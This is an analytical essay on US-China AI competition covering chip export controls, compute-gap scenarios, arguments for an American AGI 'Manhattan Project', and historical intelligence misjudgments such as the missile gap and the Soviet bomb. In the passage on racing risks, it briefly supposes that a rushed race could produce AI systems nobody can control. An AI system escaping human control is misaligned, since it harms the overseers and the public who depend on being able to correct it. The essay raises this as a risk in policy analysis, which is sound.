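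The November rule, whose deadline for existing overseas data centres falls in mid-February 2027, should provide a better test. If Alibaba and ByteDance lose their rented chips and then turn to state-planned data centres at home, while labs that never rented abroad carry on as before, the controls will be the most likely cause. If all the labs turn to those data centres at the same time, Beijing's own policy would be a better explanation.

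### A powerful state with dependent labs

The House Select Committee's reports describe the labs both as instruments of a powerful state and as heavily dependent on the United States. *DeepSeek Unmasked* portrayed DeepSeek as serving the party while relying on Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models. In April 2026 the committee wrote that Beijing wants to control the whole AI stack, and concluded that without foreign chipmaking equipment, rented chips, imported memory and stolen model capabilities, "China could not field a competitive AI industry".

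Mahmood (2026) combined the same two ideas in testimony to the committee that month. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* describes an "illicit, state-backed campaign" by a country weak in capital, talent and semiconductors. The committee itself, however, credits China with some of the world's best AI engineers.

A government can be both powerful at home and short of chips. The case for export controls requires both to be true to some degree. The state must be able to use what the labs produce, and the labs must need American goods enough that losing them would set the labs back.

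The committee has more trouble explaining the companies' behaviour. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly went to South-East Asia to train on Nvidia's chips, which is odd if Beijing wants an AI industry that runs on Chinese hardware and directs the companies accordingly. The committee says China is steering simpler work to domestic chips and using American ones to keep its best models competitive. That is possible, but companies that simply wanted the best chips they could get would have done the same. If that was their motive, their dependence on American chips is partly evidence of how little Beijing directs them.

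The emphasis on theft also complicates the case for chip controls. Mahmood argues that distillation explains why Chinese models have stayed consistently a few months behind American ones. The more of their progress comes from copying, the less Washington can expect to achieve by restricting chips alone, because copying a method takes far less computing power than discovering it. This is presumably why the committee also wants penalties for distillation.

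### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would change the gap in computing power. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress stop smuggling, restrict remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The table compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies in 2030.

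| American policy | If Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | US has 5 times as much | US has 3 times as much |
| Strict controls | US has 17 times as much | US has 5 times as much |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead in both columns. The effect is clearer in the short term, where strict controls double the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12. On these figures, the premise that controls slow the labs looks sound if Washington enforces them.

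But American policy may affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. If Huang is right, strict controls make the quick growth more likely and sales make the slow growth more likely. In the extreme case, where the policy fully determines the growth rate, the United States would have five times as much computing power as China in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would still have given it a much larger lead in 2027, but would have meant forgoing several years of sales.

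Beijing's direction of the economy matters most in this part of the argument, but the relevant direction is of chipmakers rather than labs. The state has spent heavily on chips for years and would probably continue even if Washington allowed more sales. In that case, American policy has less influence on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows, and the fair comparison is within each column of the table, where strict controls do better.

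Whether a temporary lead justifies the drawbacks of export controls depends partly on how soon AI systems can build their own successors, and whether the first country with such systems would stay ahead. Rhodium's analysts treat this as the main question dividing the two camps. They also expect Washington to follow neither policy fully, because it fears Chinese retaliation and the advisers Trump listens to keep changing. The controls could end up strict enough to keep Beijing committed to its own chips but too leaky to slow the labs much.

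## The argument from a mobilized China to an American AI race

Washington uses chip controls to slow China's labs. Some Americans want the government to go much further and organise a national race to AGI, because they expect Beijing to do the same. Their argument has four steps:

1. China's leaders have decided to race to AGI, or soon will.
2. They can mobilize the country's labs, chips and power supply for it.
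3. The first country to arrive will gain lasting dominance over the others.
4. The United States therefore has to mobilize too.

The case for export controls requires only that the Chinese state can take what a lab has made, while the race argument requires that the state has chosen AGI as its goal and can make a whole industry work towards it, which comes close to commanding it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

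Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, he predicts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems can rapidly build better ones.

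In 2024 he rated China's best models no better than those of second-tier American labs, and he wrote about what would follow "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" rather than claiming that China was already racing. He expected Beijing to outbuild the United States, because China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also expected it to steal American algorithms, because American labs guarded their research so badly that spies could easily take it. He allowed that Beijing might prove incompetent or overregulate AI, but still thought Americans should plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

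Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety reasons. He argued that a country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it controlled its systems, which a two-month lead would not allow. He considered a treaty fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence would become America's "most important national defense project".

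### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made AGI the subject of its first recommendation to Congress. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) calls for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of others. If Beijing did the same, the contracts would count as support for the labs, and the rating as compulsion of their suppliers.

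Most of the chapter's evidence on China's intentions concerns Beijing's general interest in AI. Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player in May 2017, which Chinese commentators described as their own "Sputnik moment", and the State Council issued its national AI plan two months later. The chapter's precedents for Chinese mobilization are Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, and state research programmes from the 1980s and 1990s. The commissioners also write that China is pursuing "government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models, which attributes the effort to the country even when a private company owns the lab.

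Other findings in the same chapter weaken the case. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models. It also quoted researchers who found that most of China's government guidance funds fell short, partly because of unrealistic goals and incompetent managers.

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely searched the 793-page annual report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found only a few mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations to build it. Yet one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials warned of a Soviet lead that did not exist. The commissioners say the chapter draws on a public hearing, consultations with experts and open sources, though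 they may have had reasons they did not print.

Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". The most serious is in the recommendation itself, which defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people that would also surpass the best human minds at every task. Congress would need to know which of these very different standards it was paying to meet.

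### What became of the proposal

There is no public sign that Congress has funded such a programme. The commission's next report urged a large quantum initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). A classified annex to the report contained a recommendation on the technology race with China, including AI, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, so the commissioners may have repeated their idea there. In March 2026 Luong reprinted the 2024 definition of AGI in the glossary of a staff paper, but the paper's argument was about open models and factory data.

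The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed the goal. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calls the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI progress in 2026 has made Krishnan's view harder to defend. David Sacks, another adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Under that definition, the United States wins by selling chips and software to as many countries as possible, and reaching AGI first matters less.

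### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

The government's main policy documents suggest that it has other priorities. American Affairs points out that AI Plus, the 2025 plan with targets for adoption, mentions neither the United States nor competition. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The State Council published the plan a month after the White House's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, so the Council had an obvious opportunity to respond in kind. In the People's Daily, the planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country benefits from such technologies by using them widely, even if another country had them first.

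Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Their spending fits this description. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But Chan attributes the pattern partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing or the labs would want if they had more of both.

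Governments can also hide their plans, and American Affairs warns against taking the Chinese documents at face value. A secret AGI programme would need enormous computing power, though, and Transformer reports no concerted attempt by Beijing to centralise it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that neither country has the level of secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Beijing has moved a little in that direction by restricting engineers' travel and drafting export controls on AI. But it still lets its labs publish their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a race for decisive military advantage.

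Most of the evidence on the other side is from 2026. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures", but Brookings' Chan says these are aimed at breaking through American export controls, particularly on semiconductors. He calls the chip effort itself "Manhattan Project-like". More chips would help a later push for AGI, but they would also help with everything in AI Plus.

The same five-year plan contains a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. The Chinese term is also less loaded than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose AI". Still, the clause puts some form of AGI on the national agenda. American Affairs sees new reasons to think party officials take superintelligence seriously, and Reuters' sources described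 officials as deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos model. Such officials might decide to race, but they might also tighten their control of the labs or seek talks with Washington.

Several founders do want AGI. According to *American Affairs*, the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have each called it their mission and hope to reach it by scaling up language models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Other prominent Chinese scientists think that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. They include Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute in Beijing devoted to general AI.

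Transformer doubts that the founders have enough money for their ambitions, and compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison is out of date, because in 2026 Zhipu raised about five times its earlier total and DeepSeek raised even more.

Some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, with growing budgets, but there is no good public evidence that China's leaders have decided to race. If a private Chinese lab built AGI first, Washington would still worry, because Beijing could demand the model. But the lab would have only the chips and engineers it could pay for, while the argument for an American Manhattan Project for AGI depends on China committing the whole country's resources.

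### Could Beijing mobilize the labs?

In Project 596, the Chinese state concentrated scarce scientists and materials on a single goal, but it employed those scientists and knew what it wanted them to build. Today most of the relevant people work for competing companies, and nobody knows for certain how to build AGI. Beijing could compel the companies to cooperate, and its power to stop engineers from leaving the country would help. Its record of organising the AI industry is less encouraging, since local governments built too many data centres and DeepSeek couldn't train a model on the Chinese chips that officials had encouraged it to use.

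Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness was more about construction than about control of the labs, and here the evidence is mixed. He was right about electricity. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it built the equivalent of the entire American grid, according to Brookings. But he expected power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and so far Chinese labs have mainly been short of chips. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the best lithography machines, so they make advanced chips on older ones, at a higher cost and with more defects. They hope to go from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers of advanced chips a year within one or two years. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its chips.)

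Mobilization might help most by pooling the chips that China already has. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the United States has between six and twelve times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027. At the lower figure, a single project with every Chinese AI chip would have about as much computing power as one American company if six companies split the American total equally. That would be enough for a serious attempt at AGI, but it would leave no chips for the chatbots, factories and government offices that AI Plus is supposed to serve. Beijing would also lose the benefits of having several labs try different ideas.

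Chinese labs have also come within months of American ones without the mobilization that Aschenbrenner expected. He was right that China could compete, and arguably understated how well. But private companies achieved most of this while competing with each other, so it is not evidence for a state-run race.

### How long a lead would last

Amadori and colleagues call the belief in lasting dominance the "dominance doctrine" and identify three assumptions behind it, none of which depends on who directs China's labs. The first is that AI systems will take over most AI research, so that the leader pulls further ahead every month. The second is that the leader will be able to turn its advantage into weapons that overwhelm any defence, including nuclear forces. The third is that the leader will keep control of its own systems.

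Recent experience suggests that leads are short. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Supporters of the doctrine can reply that people were still doing the research when the gap shrank, and that automated research would change this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the main critics of the race story, considers such a change plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite other sceptics who expect spies to copy any breakthrough, or who doubt that even superintelligence could defeat every countermeasure protecting a nuclear force.

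### Where the race story comes from

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. They agree, and suspect that some of these actors believe the story while others exaggerate the threat on purpose.

Transformer gives the most detailed public account of how companies have used the story. Its author wrote the underlying research paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article isn't independent support for him, but many of its examples are on the public record:

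- In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
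- In its 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. It used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Aschenbrenner had a financial interest too, at least after he published. He started a hedge fund that manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, industries that would gain from the build-out he recommended. But someone who believed the forecast would probably invest the same way.

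Abiri describes the political result as a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules because they expect faster AI development to make them more secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China. The ban did not become law.

Companies use the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Their lobbying is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing is doing, since a company can profit from a threat whether it is real or invented.

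Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" fits the story of a race to superintelligence better than the wider rivalry. Beijing used competitive language in its 2017 plan, which aimed to "build China's first-mover advantage" in AI. According to Transformer, that plan first made Americans afraid of losing to China. American companies then had every reason to amplify the fear, which already had some basis in China's stated aims.

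### What racing could cost

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. First, the United States could lose. Second, the race could lead to war, for example if one country attacked because it feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for a crisis. Third, both countries could cut back on safety work to save time and build systems that nobody can control.

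Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly to prevent that last outcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan depends on Beijing not trying to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and on Washington then using its lead to improve safety. They see little interest in doing so from the Trump administration. They also worry that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

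They write that even without a treaty, Washington could share methods for keeping AI under control, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would be harder if the same research also made models more capable, as it sometimes does.

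### A race that could start tomorrow

Supporters of an American mobilization can accept nearly all the evidence about Beijing's current priorities. Their best reply comes from Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, which compares China to Google in late 2022. Google seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out, but it became a serious competitor within a year and a half of turning its full attention to the problem. China's leaders could change their minds just as quickly, perhaps after seeing what the next American model can do. Power stations and data centres take years to build, so if the United States waited for proof, it might start too late.

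This is a good argument for preparation. Washington could help labs protect their secrets, make it easier to build power lines and watch for signs of a Chinese programme without announcing a race. It would probably get some warning, because Beijing would have to either build new chip factories, which takes years, or move most of China's AI chips to one project, which would disrupt services that hundreds of millions of people use. The warning might still be short, since the best Chinese models are only three to eight months behind the best American ones. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, even a brief delay in noticing would matter.

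The reply is a weaker justification for racing now, because if China has not yet decided whether to start a crash programme, an American one might persuade it to do so.

### How the race could cause itself

Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their scenario, American leaders announce a race, restrict China's access to technology and perhaps fund a crash programme. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants permanent dominance. Those who favour caution lose influence, and Beijing concentrates its chips and engineers on AGI. Americans then cite the Chinese programme as proof that they were right.

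There is some evidence for the early steps. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. This is only one person's account, but the American export controls are a larger example. Chan of Brookings says they "sent shockwaves through China's party-state system" and led the country to speed up its effort to build a domestic chip supply chain. Beijing had wanted to lead in chips since 2014, so the controls accelerated an existing policy.

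No comparable effort to build AGI has followed yet. If one does, it might be a reaction to AI progress itself and not to American policy. Aschenbrenner expected impressive models to wake up both governments without any help from speeches. These signs would help to tell the two explanations apart:

| | If Beijing is reacting to an American race | If Beijing is reacting to AI progress |
|---|---|---|
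| Timing | A Chinese programme follows an American one or new US restrictions | It follows a striking new model, whoever built it |
| Reasons officials give | American plans and threats | What the new models can do |
| Chinese safety advocates | Lose influence when Washington's language hardens | Gain or lose influence regardless of what Washington says |
| After Washington eases off | The effort slows | The effort continues |

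Earlier events don't settle whether China reacts to technical advances or to American government action. China's 2017 plan came two months after AlphaGo's victory, and not after an American government programme. But two months is a short time to write a national plan, so the match may only have added urgency. Officials' worries about Mythos in 2026 are consistent with both explanations, because they feared the model's hacking capabilities and also what Washington might do with them.

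Beijing also kept tightening its control over the labs after Washington eased its chip restrictions in January 2026. That fits the second column slightly better, although Beijing has good reason to prepare for being cut off again.

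## Earlier misjudgments of rivals' state technology programmes

Both sides of the argument about an AI race use history. Lovely compares American talk of a Chinese AGI programme to the missile gap, a Soviet lead that did not exist. People who fear falling behind can point to the Soviet atomic bomb, which came nearly four years before the date the CIA thought most likely. American officials greatly overestimated what the Soviet missile programme would soon achieve and underestimated the bomb programme.

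### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. The next year, in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the US intelligence agencies wrote that Moscow could have 500 ICBMs ready by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. They had evidence from four to six test flights, and admitted they had "no direct evidence" that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile. In a footnote, they explained that they had picked the figure of 500 arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity.

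That figure described what Soviet industry could do. In early 1960 the agencies forecast how many launchers the Soviets would actually have. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint a CIA history that compares the forecasts with the real numbers:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
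| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Its low end was based on one factory making the missiles, and its high end on two. The agencies also calculated how many ICBMs Soviet planners would need for various purposes. The *National Intelligence Estimate* conceded that these calculations were "especially sensitive" to any difference between American and Soviet assumptions. The assumptions differed greatly. The first Soviet ICBM was a cumbersome rocket that could not stay fuelled for long, so Moscow deployed only a few and waited for a better model.

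The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

Some evidence suggested that the Soviet Union was not rushing to build ICBMs. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but had counted only 15 when it met in August. It concluded that the Soviet effort was not a crash programme. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a force of 500 ICBMs would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was failing to find the evidence.

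By August 1960 the US Air Force was forecasting 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate, because it ran America's bombers and long-range missiles. But the Army and Navy competed with it for money and so had a motive to estimate low, and their figure was the closest to the truth. A forecaster's interest in an estimate is a reason to check it, but isn't enough to show whether the estimate is wrong.

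Officials also disagreed about what they should estimate. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the standard had changed. A similar confusion arises over Chinese labs, because the claim that they "answer to Beijing" is about what Beijing does, not what it has the power to compel.

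Spy satellites and a human source settled the question of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, took more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported the following spring that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. In September the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet strength at the time to 10 to 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still thought there were about 50.

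The same document put Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, much as the agencies had estimated before. Most were within range of Europe. The Soviets had built a large missile force after all, but most of it couldn't reach the United States.

By then Washington had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Kennedy adviser Carl Kaysen argued that American missile plans were based on an exaggerated estimate and might provoke a Soviet build-up. The administration settled on 1,200 ICBMs anyway. By 1972 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBM launchers. The forecasters of 1960 were right that Moscow wanted a large force but badly wrong about when it would have one, and the American response to their forecasts may have contributed to the Soviet build-up.

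### A Soviet network and a Japanese computer

In 1961 Soviet scientists proposed a nationwide network of computer centres to manage the planned economy. They drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and that year the Communist Party's new programme gave cybernetics a crucial role in building communism. The historian Slava Gerovitch argues in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that CIA analysts apparently mistook the scientists' enthusiasm for government policy.

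John Ford, who led the CIA's work on Soviet cybernetics, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials on the subject on 15 October 1962 when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics. He warned that self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries by 1970.

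In 1964 the CIA reported that architects were already drawing up plans for the network's Moscow centre. The institute responsible for the idea had a few crowded rooms and no computer. It got its first computer in 1967 and installed it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two machines. The CIA also identified 350 computer centres that might become nodes, but these rarely had more than one computer and were not connected to each other.

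The Soviet state had endorsed cybernetics, but its agencies did not cooperate. Officials whose power depended on the old way of planning delayed the reform until it failed. The Defence Ministry was building its own network and refused to share it. It told the economists that the ministry got all the money it asked for while they got none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any. An analyst who had read only the party programme could not have known this, and counting how often AI appears in a Chinese five-year plan can lead to the same mistake.

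Outside experts corrected this error fairly quickly. In 1963 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, convened a panel that dismissed the threat. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet work on economic planning went no further than what American companies were already doing. Herbert Simon, an AI researcher who took part, recalled that a different answer would have brought his field "all the funding it could possibly use for years to come". When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. American AI research received generous military funding from 1963, but Gerovitch doesn't show that the scare was the cause.

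Twenty years later Americans worried about Japan. In 1982 its trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort with the country's big electronics companies to build computers that could reason. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the project was a challenge to the world. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the AI pioneer John McCarthy described it as an attempt to "break out of the habit of copying".

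Unlike the Soviet network, the Fifth Generation had a budget, a staff and companies that did the work. It produced experimental machines, but they found almost no commercial use, and ordinary computers improved so fast that few customers needed special ones. The Japanese state did direct this project, but the project failed to deliver the expected capability because nobody knew how to make a computer reason well.

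The United States responded with Strategic Computing, a programme of about $1 billion that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993. According to Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, the Japanese project served as a reason for the funding. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, write that Robert Kahn, the DARPA official behind the programme, conceived it as "a source of patronage for his professional family". If so, he had his own reasons to want the money, and the Japanese project made it easier to request. The programme produced useful technology, but Roland and Shiman find that it never achieved machine intelligence either.

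### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor organisation expected the Soviets to have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. The forecast became less accurate with more analysis. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to President Truman, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The agency repeated that date in a report on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets tested their bomb five days later.

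The CIA told Truman that it had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to judge how fast the Soviets would build an atomic bomb. But the Soviets didn't have to repeat that experience. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that they had spies in the American project, German scientists they had captured, and a published American account of the work. They also knew for certain that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they started.

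Analysts relied even more on the belief that the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Some American ore was more than 50% uranium, while the Soviets had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2%. The lack of rich ore did handicap the Soviets, but they found usable deposits in the Urals and learned to process poor ore. American analysts had based their estimates of Soviet reserves on geological surveys from before the war.

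The analysts had evidence that the surveys were wrong. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, a metal useful for producing uranium. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts saw that the shipments implied two large reactors, but they decided that the Soviets didn't have enough ore to supply them and did not change their estimated timetable.

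Washington now controls chips that China badly needs, as it once controlled uranium that the Soviet Union badly needed. In both cases it was easy to assume that the shortage would determine how fast the rival progressed. DeepSeek's efficient models came as a surprise, as the Soviet bomb had. The uranium case is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume a rival will find no way around such controls. It doesn't show that the controls are useless, since the bomb might have come sooner without them.

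Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said a few weeks after the test that he didn't think "we were taken by surprise". But the government acted as though it had been surprised. Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and by the end of that year the CIA had abolished the office that made the forecast and that had also failed to foresee the Korean War.

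The Soviet atomic bomb project is the most useful precedent for people who worry about a Chinese state push for AGI. The state commanded the project, the secret police ran it, and it succeeded sooner than Western analysts expected. But like China's own bomb project, it had a clear goal and its own scientists, and a push for AGI would start without either.

### Sputnik and the doubts about Chinese companies

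The CIA anticipated Sputnik, though the launch is often described as an intelligence failure. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, cite a December 1955 estimate that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and a March 1957 estimate that they could do so before the end of 1957. The Soviets had also announced their intention in 1955. President Eisenhower passed over an Army rocket that was expected to be ready about a year before its Navy rival, because he preferred the Navy's more scientific satellite and saw no need to hurry. Ryan and Keeley's article appeared in the CIA's own journal, which has an interest in defending the agency, but the dates of the two estimates support their account.

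The public, though, was surprised by Soviet rocketry, and this made it easier for Americans who had underrated it in one year to overrate it for the next three. In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA conceded that its estimates had contributed to that crisis, but mainly blamed the impression that Soviet rockets and satellites had made on everyone, including the people writing the estimates.

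Opinion about Chinese technology has swung in a similar way. In 2011 Elon Musk laughed when a television interviewer named the Chinese carmaker BYD as a competitor to Tesla, but by 2025 BYD was selling more battery-electric cars than Tesla. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner rated China's best AI models no better than those of second-tier American labs, and seven months later R1 came close to the best. Both were giving opinions, not official forecasts with numbers and dates, so it's hard to say how common or large such errors were. The familiar reasoning behind them, that Chinese companies copy and don't invent, resembles what McCarthy wrote about Japan.

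After DeepSeek released R1, some Americans who had doubted that a Chinese start-up could build such a model began to treat the company as a product of national strategy. They had corrected their view of what DeepSeek could do, but the model itself was no evidence for their new claim about who was behind it.

### Why the same habits produce opposite errors

Discounting every official warning would not have prevented these mistakes. Secrecy hid both the absence of Soviet missile bases and the progress of Soviet reactors. Analysts who assumed Moscow would act as Washington would in its place overestimated its missiles and expected its bomb later than it came. Soviet public statements were no guide either. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have, and Stalin kept quiet about the bomb so that the Americans wouldn't speed up. Beijing's silence about AGI in AI Plus is therefore only modest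 evidence that it isn't interested.

The best clues to whether a programme was going well were the things it would need to succeed. Five hundred ICBMs would have required a huge construction force, and a national network would have required computers. Trainloads of pure calcium would have had little use without reactors. In each case someone had this evidence or could have got it, but the people in charge gave more weight to a boast, a plan or a pre-war survey.

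The same check would work for a Chinese state programme to build AGI. If the programme pooled the labs' chips and engineers, the labs would probably stop releasing some of their competing models. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that this has happened.

### How far the cases apply to Chinese AI

Writers cite these episodes because they are famous mistakes, so the episodes can't show how often intelligence agencies misjudge foreign technology. The accurate estimate of medium-range missiles is less famous and appears in few arguments about AI. The two House chairmen made a similarly selective choice when they cited Huawei, ZTE and DJI as precedents, since they left out any warnings about Chinese companies that proved unfounded.

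The bigger difference is that outsiders can measure much of what Chinese labs produce. Nobody in Washington could examine a Soviet missile in 1960, but anyone with enough computing power can download Moonshot's best open model and test it. A lab could have something better that it hasn't released, and estimates differ on whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind the American models, but an error of six months is much smaller than the errors of the missile gap.

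Intent and control are much easier to misjudge than capability. In 1961, analysts could count Soviet launchers in satellite photographs, but they still had to work out why there were so few, and Penkovskiy's reports helped. Similarly, testers can learn from a model's weights what it does, but not whether a founder, a customer or a ministry wanted that behaviour. In most of the historical cases, analysts inferred a capability from a plan. With Chinese AI, they can see the capability and often infer a plan from it, and none of the historical cases shows how reliable that is.

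Analysts using either framing may assume, as earlier analysts did, that a rival resembles something familiar. Some may picture Beijing running a crash programme like those once run by Washington or Moscow, as the commission did in 2024 when it cited China's atomic bomb project in its case for an American Manhattan Project. Others may picture Liang Wenfeng as having the freedom of a founder in California. The evidence on the labs' research supports the second picture better, but Liang needs an official's permission to travel, which a Californian founder would not.

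Estimates of how much the state controls a lab can also go out of date much faster than estimates of missiles. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies could say that Soviet ICBM strength would not rise much for several months, because Moscow was waiting for a better missile that was still being tested. Beijing could tighten its control of a lab within a day by ordering it to stop publishing its models.
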